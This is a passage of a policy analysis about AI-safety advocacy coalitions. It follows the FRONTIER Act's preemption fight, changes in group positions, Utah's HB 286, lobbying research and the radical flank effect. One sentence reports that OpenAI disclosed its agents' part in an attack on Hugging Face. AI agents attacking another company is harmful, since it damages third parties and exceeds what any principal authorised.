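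### Which groups changed position

Public Knowledge, a consumer group, changed its position the most. It opposed the June draft because the preemption clause would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules, but offered to work with the sponsors. After the sponsors narrowed the clause to leave child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing to the states, Public Knowledge called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI* from Lori Trahan's office.

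Several AI safety specialists also moved towards support. In *What They're Saying*, a set of comments compiled by Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock, who had advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was much better than the draft but still had important problems. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Leicht thought the bill worth pursuing. Trahan's office chose these comments to promote the bill, so they are weak evidence of how many groups supported it.

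The list includes no union or civil rights organisation. ARI said the bill improved on the draft but still objected to preemption. So the alliance that opposed the draft in June had partly split by the end of July, mostly between groups that specialise in AI policy and groups with wider concerns.

AI safety specialists were among the bill's warmest supporters, which is surprising given the state laws it would still have overridden. The narrower clause spared most of the laws that unions, parents and consumer groups cared about. It was aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which AI safety groups had helped to pass, and it no longer expired. The specialists presumably valued those state laws mainly for the safety they provided and thought the federal bill would provide more. Leicht wanted them to consider this trade, and at least some of them were free to make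 it once the terms improved.

### Why the terms improved

The sponsors probably narrowed the preemption clause in response to criticism rather than to that summer's incidents. They announced the bill on 21 July, two days before its formal introduction and the same day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. That left almost no time to redraft the clause after the disclosure. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, did cite the incident when the bill came out.

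It's harder to say which critics brought about the changes to the bill. Trahan thanked Public Knowledge for detailed comments, and the changes match them. But ARI's advertisements and the two letters put pressure on her in the same weeks, and a legislator under attack has more reason to listen to a group that suggests how to answer the criticism. Public Knowledge could not have done that if it had refused to discuss any preemption.

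The next improvement came after the Democrats won both chambers in November. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. The 130 groups had asked for this in June, but the July bill left it out. Trahan conceded the point only after the election, so the new majority probably mattered more than the groups' letter. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, had also said he would reject a federal ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

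The new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Waiting therefore brought better terms, as ARI had predicted. But ARI could not have known in June that the Democrats would win the Senate by 12 seats or that AI agents would attack another company, and its strategy might not work again without similar luck.

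### Better terms but fewer partners

Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes by the end of November, and she was considering going ahead without him. He still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress began on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. So the bill may lose its most important Republican if Trahan improves the clause on preemption.

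Floor preemption would remove much of what companies stood to gain from the July bill, which would have let them follow one set of rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. Under a federal floor, a company would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state rule. Courts or officials would also have to decide which rules are stricter, which can be unclear. For example, a state might require incident reports sooner than federal law does, but from fewer companies. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA told a panel on 1 December that companies want "a harmonized national approach", as Keith reports, and a floor would not give them one.

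The coalition's members also want different federal laws. Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, and has another that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous systems. A new group called Irreplaceable has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development. All of them can oppose a moratorium on state laws, but a legislator who votes for Trahan's audits may disappoint members who want a halt.

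AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no consensus on preemption or on which safety rules to pass. Nat Purser of AVERI was more hopeful than she had been a year earlier and saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. She may be right, since many of the competing proposals include audits and incident reports. In September, Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits.

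A deal with defenders of states' rights also looks more possible than Leicht suggests. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, signed the state lawmakers' letter against the June draft and told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he also said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states should keep control of child safety, deepfakes and fraud. The July bill divided responsibility in much the same way.

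### Utah's HB 286

Fiefia's own bill, HB 286, shows that support from both parties may matter little if the White House objects. The bill covered much the same developers as SB 53. It would have required safety plans and incident reports, and let whistleblowers sue. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and might attract minors. Fiefia had combined rules on catastrophic risk with rules that parents' groups and conservatives wanted, as advocates of broad coalitions recommend.

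The White House said in its letter of 12 February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Fiefia says he withdrew the bill. It had a sponsor from the governing party and no recorded opposition in committee, but Senate leaders had to decide whether to defy a president of their own party over it.

Fiefia still won his Republican primary in Utah in June, beating a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, though the vote was not a referendum on his AI bill, HB 286. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have blocked most of the bill's duties on developers but left its protections for minors in place. Trahan's November version would let Utah keep any part that is stricter than the federal law.

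The FRONTIER Act had equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sponsors in July, but it faces the same obstacle more acutely because Trump can veto a federal bill. In his March framework, he asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrides state laws, which is very different from a bill with mandatory audits and floor preemption. Fiefia told the December panel he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months. Butler, who runs EPIC and opposes broad preemption, did not expect one by then either, and Schruers doubted that any federal law would be comprehensive.

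## Deciding whether to join, on what terms, and judging the result

Groups often have to decide whether to join a coalition before they know what the bill will contain or whether it can pass. Suppose unions and civil rights groups are promoting a broad AI bill and invite a small AI safety group to join them. The safety group mainly wants outside audits of frontier developers.

The group should begin by writing down its demand and the least it would accept. For example, it might want audits every six months with published results, but accept yearly audits as long as companies can't pick their own auditors. Otherwise, it could give up everything it cared about through small concessions that each looked reasonable.

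Then the group should estimate what would happen if it stayed out. The coalition might pass the bill anyway, perhaps with audits included because another member wants them. The group might also win something smaller by itself, such as more money for government testing. If it assumes that staying out would get it nothing, it will overestimate the value of joining.

A group should also find out whether the coalition needs it. If the partners only want another name on a letter, joining will hardly change the bill's chances, and they have little reason to accept the group's terms. If nobody else can draft audit standards or get a meeting with a particular committee chair, the group can ask for more. It can test this by asking the partners which clause they would change to bring it in.

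The next step is to list the deals that membership would rule out and guess how likely someone is to offer each one, since losing a deal that nobody will offer does no harm. For instance, a group allied with defenders of state laws could not accept the bargain with accelerationists that Leicht proposed.

The group can then negotiate terms and set a date to review its membership, which should follow an event that could change the decision to join, such as a committee vote or an election. It helps to write down at the start what would make the group leave, because by the time of the review its staff will have friends in the coalition and leaving will feel disloyal.

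### How often campaigns change policy

People can easily overestimate a bill's chances because they remember the campaigns that succeeded. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides a better basis for estimating them. Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials in Washington. They picked lobbyists at random from disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active organisations, and asked each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. They then followed each issue for four years.

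| Result | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy had not changed on 69% of the issues after two years and on 59% after four. When it did change, it usually changed a lot. Most campaigns were also long. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying started before the first two-year period and continued after it.

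The president's position made a large difference. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that people seeking change had a 24% chance of getting at least part of it within two years if the administration was not defending the status quo, and 6% if it was. People defending the status quo had an 88% chance of keeping it if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. These estimates are rough because the administration defended the status quo on only 18 issues and pushed for change on only 12.

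The number of advocates on a side was barely related to its success. The correlation was about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it could easily have arisen by chance. Lobbying spending was not a much better predictor. The side that spent more got what it wanted on 52% of the issues where the researchers could compare spending. Baumgartner and colleagues think this is partly because strong campaigns provoke strong opposition and most sides include both rich and poor groups. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that allies are useless.

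The interviews took place before super PACs existed, and few of the issues resembled AI. The results are also open to interpretation. In a review of the book, Yackee (2010) asked whether change on 40% of issues within four years shows a bias towards the status quo or frequent policy change. The Progressive Policy Institute suggested the success rate might have passed 50% if the study had lasted longer.

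For a group seeking binding AI rules that Trump opposes, 6% is still a reasonable first guess at the chance of success over the next two years. The group can then adjust that guess for what it knows about the bill, such as whether both parties sponsor it. By the same figures, the coalition that defeated preemption in Congress did better than we would expect, because it was defending the status quo against the White House.

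### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the law the group wants is worth 100 points to it. Alone, it has a 5% chance of getting that law and a 10% chance of a side deal worth 40 points. If it joins the coalition, the chance of a law rises to 15%, but it can no longer take the side deal. The group's demand has a 60% chance of staying in the bill through drafting, and a law without it is worth nothing to the group. Joining also damages the group's reputation, a loss of 2 points whatever happens to the bill.

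| | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **Staying out** | | |
| Law | 5% × 100 | 5 |
| Side deal | 10% × 40 | 4 |
| Total | | **9** |
| **Joining** | | |
| Law that includes the demand | 15% × 60% × 100 | 9 |
| Reputation | | −2 |
| Total | | **7** |

The group should stay out, even though joining would triple the chance of a law. Joining would be better only if the demand were more likely to survive. If its chance of surviving is *s*, joining is worth 15*s* − 2, which exceeds the 9 from staying out only if *s* is above 11/15, or about 73%. The group should ask to see the draft text and find out which partners would defend its clause before it agrees to anything.

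The answer also depends on how likely a side deal is. If the chance were 5% instead of 10%, staying out would be worth 7, the same as joining. If there were no chance, staying out would be worth only 5, and the group should join.

The jump from 5% to 15% may be too large, because the number of allies was only weakly related to success in Baumgartner's study. A group with unusual expertise or contacts might make that much difference, but one that adds only its signature probably wouldn't. The example also leaves out any harm from a law passed without the demand. If that law would override useful state rules, the group should subtract something for the chance that joining helps to pass it.

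Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, and a group that wants to join can easily choose numbers that justify joining. It's safer for two people to fill in the table separately and then discuss the biggest difference between their answers.

### Terms and what they give up

In the example, joining would be worth 11 points if the coalition let the group keep its chance of a side deal. The partners might well refuse, because an ally who may settle separately is less useful to them. Other terms also protect the group but have drawbacks.

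In a single-issue coalition, members work together on one bill and owe each other nothing on other subjects. The group doesn't have to take up a second cause, but it can't expect the union's help with its next bill either.

A right to approve joint statements keeps the group's name off claims it doesn't believe. Every other member will want the same right, so the coalition will respond more slowly. After a serious AI incident, reporters will have finished their stories before 12 organisations have approved a quotation. Members can reduce the delay by approving a few general statements in advance.

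A right to dissent publicly lets a coalition member criticise an amendment or say that it supports the bill for different reasons. But public dissent makes the coalition look less united, and opponents may use one member's criticism against the whole bill.

When coalition members disclose their funders, each can see whose interests it may be serving. This would matter to a small group asked to support OpenAI's and Common Sense Media's ballot measure. But some donors value their privacy and may stop giving. Members can limit the loss by disclosing only large donations, or by naming donors to each other but not to the public, although private disclosure does less to answer outside critics.

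Coalition members can agree in advance on when a member may leave and what it may say afterwards. Our AI safety group could ask to leave without criticism if the bill lets companies choose their own auditors. But the other members will want exits too, and a sponsor can't rely on partners who might all leave the night before a vote. One solution is to let any member leave before the committee votes, and after that only if the bill loses a clause that member named at the start.

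A group with little leverage won't get all of these terms. If it can get only one, it should probably choose a way to leave, because that limits the damage if it has misjudged the others.

### Working together without joining

Groups can exchange information without forming an alliance. They might tell each other which legislators are undecided, what an official asked about in a meeting, or which clause a committee is about to change. A lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues that his group and a friendly legislator's vote-counting team traded such information every day. Groups don't have to agree on the best law to do this, so PauseAI could trade information with a group that wants only audits. But neither could stop the other from using what it learned, so a sensible group would limit what it shares.

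A group can also sign a single letter and do nothing more. This is a good choice when the group agrees with the text but doesn't trust the partners enough to negotiate alongside them. But its name stays on the letter, and it has no say in what the organisers do next. The group should sign a dated letter about a particular version of the bill, so that nobody can present its signature as support for a later version.

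Finally, groups can divide the work, with radicals demanding a halt to frontier AI development and organising protests while moderates offer legislators an audit bill. PauseAI argues that AI safety needs organised public support alongside policy work. It reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with it but said she couldn't act without such support. On this view, protesters help by giving politicians a reason to act. Another argument is that radicals help by making moderates look reasonable.

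### Whether radicals make moderates look reasonable

Social scientists call this the radical flank effect. It can also hurt the moderates, if people blame them for what the radicals do. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in two online experiments with Americans. Participants read about a campaign group, whose tactics and aims the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

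The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 on a seven-point scale when the first group had used peaceful tactics, and 5.25 when it had blocked traffic and doused streets and meat trucks with blood. The second experiment, on climate change, had 1,656 participants. Property damage and stone-throwing by the first group raised support for the moderates from 69.31 to 73.15 on a 100-point scale. Both effects are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The first group lost more support by using radical tactics than the moderates gained, with its own support falling from 3.94 to 2.99 in the first experiment.

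Radical aims did not significantly affect support for the moderates in the climate experiment, where the first group wanted either to end all fossil fuel use within a year or to phase out some uses over 15 years. This is evidence against the idea that demanding a halt to AI makes audits look moderate, since groups such as PauseAI have radical aims but peaceful tactics. However, the participants were members of the public, and a legislator looking for a compromise might react differently.

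Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour finding a positive effect. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes the contrast obvious. Opponents of a real movement would also try to persuade people that the moderates and radicals were the same.

Later studies have had mixed results. In Dasch, Bellm and colleagues' *The Radical Flank*, a British experiment with 485 people found that a violent faction increased support for the moderates, while an American one with 455 found only that the radicals lost support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 people in France, found no benefit for a moderate group. Extreme protests also reduced support for climate policies, and the more extreme the protest, the bigger the fall. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate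 protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies in which extreme tactics made people dislike the activists without reducing support for the wider movement.

Some evidence also comes from a real protest. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which suggests the protest contributed. But a UN climate summit took place at the same time and could explain some of the increase. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies.

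The effect is too small and inconsistent to plan a campaign around, even setting aside the harm that violence and property damage do. AI safety groups also have reason to expect the negative version. Transformer reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, another protest group. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but the incident still raised questions about AI safety activism as a whole. If moderates and radicals divide the work, they should keep separate staff, money and spokespeople, and the moderates should be ready to condemn violence immediately.

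### Several organisations or one

Groups that share an aim must also decide whether to stay separate or combine. Leicht wants more AI safety organisations, partly because employees of AI companies are about to become very rich when their companies go public. If their donations all go through two or three groups, opponents will have an easy target.

Leicht's better argument is that no single organisation can be credible to everyone. A right-wing presidential candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist may want to hear about the risks, but not from a group with ties to AI companies. Leicht also thinks nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, so a united movement could get its policy through Congress and then find that it doesn't make AI safer.

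The case for one large organisation is that it can put all its money and expertise behind one strategy, keep specialists through several Congresses, and give legislators one place to ask what AI safety supporters would accept. If five groups give different answers, an opponent can quote whichever is most convenient. Baumgartner's study suggests that such division is a common problem for people seeking change. On 22 of the 98 issues, advocates of different changes worked against each other, while defenders of the status quo almost always united.

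Leicht would accept some fights between safety groups because competition might improve their policies and messages. He also doubts that extra money would help a large organisation much. Once a group has persuaded a few lawmakers to care, he argues, most further spending goes into expensive election contests. The Bores race supports this argument, but it is weaker for spending on lawyers and technical staff, whom small groups can rarely afford.

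Separate organisations seem better for winning over politicians who distrust each other. They could still share some of the expensive technical work, and they should try to agree on a common text once a bill has a realistic chance. Otherwise, a legislator who wants to avoid the vote can say that even the safety groups can't agree.

### Judging whether a campaign made a difference

To look for copied wording, a group should keep dated copies of its submissions and compare the drafts of the bill from before and after each one. A match is convincing if the wording is unusual and nobody else proposed it. If 20 groups asked for yearly audits, finding yearly audits in the bill is little evidence that any one group was responsible. The group should also check that its clause still has an effect, because a narrow definition elsewhere in the bill can make it useless.

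A campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, but a group can write down beforehand what it expects the bill to say without the campaign, and ask a neutral expert to do the same. It can also look at similar bills in states where it didn't campaign, though this is only a rough check because states differ in other ways.

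A more careful method is process tracing, in which an investigator reconstructs a decision step by step and looks for evidence that fits one explanation but not the others. Suppose our AI safety group says its memo persuaded a committee to add a clause that stops companies from choosing their own auditors. If staff wrote the clause before the memo arrived, the claim is false. If the memo came first, the claim is possible but unproven, because other people may have suggested the same thing that week. If the clause repeats a mistake in the memo, the claim is very likely true.

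The investigator should look just as hard for evidence of rival explanations, such as the sponsor needing the clause to win a colleague's vote. Friendly staff may exaggerate a group's influence out of politeness, so it's worth also interviewing people who opposed the clause.

Many of the numbers that campaigns publish measure activity rather than results. Meetings show access, signatures show that people were willing to be named, and views show even less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million. That is good evidence about how to reach an audience, but it doesn't show whether any viewer contacted a legislator or any legislator changed their mind.

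The passage of a law can also give a misleading picture of what a group achieved. One bill in Baumgartner's study, on preventing needle injuries in hospitals, passed both chambers of Congress without a vote against it. A group that joined that campaign in its last month could truthfully say it had backed a winning bill, but its support probably made no difference. Some victories also don't last. Environmentalists welcomed a Clinton administration limit on mining facilities, but President George W. Bush's appointees later removed it.

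Failure in Congress can be misleading too, because a policy may still be adopted elsewhere. When Congress dropped a provision to make AIDS drugs cheaper in Africa, President Clinton adopted it by executive order. A group judging its results should therefore check what agencies, states and companies did, as well as the final bill.

Luck makes it harder still to learn from one campaign. A coalition with a 15% chance of passing a law will probably fail even if joining was the right choice. At the review date, the group should therefore return to its original estimates and check whether its demand is still in the latest draft, whether anyone has offered a side deal, and whether the partners have done the work they promised. If it wouldn't join the coalition today on the same terms, it should renegotiate them or leave.
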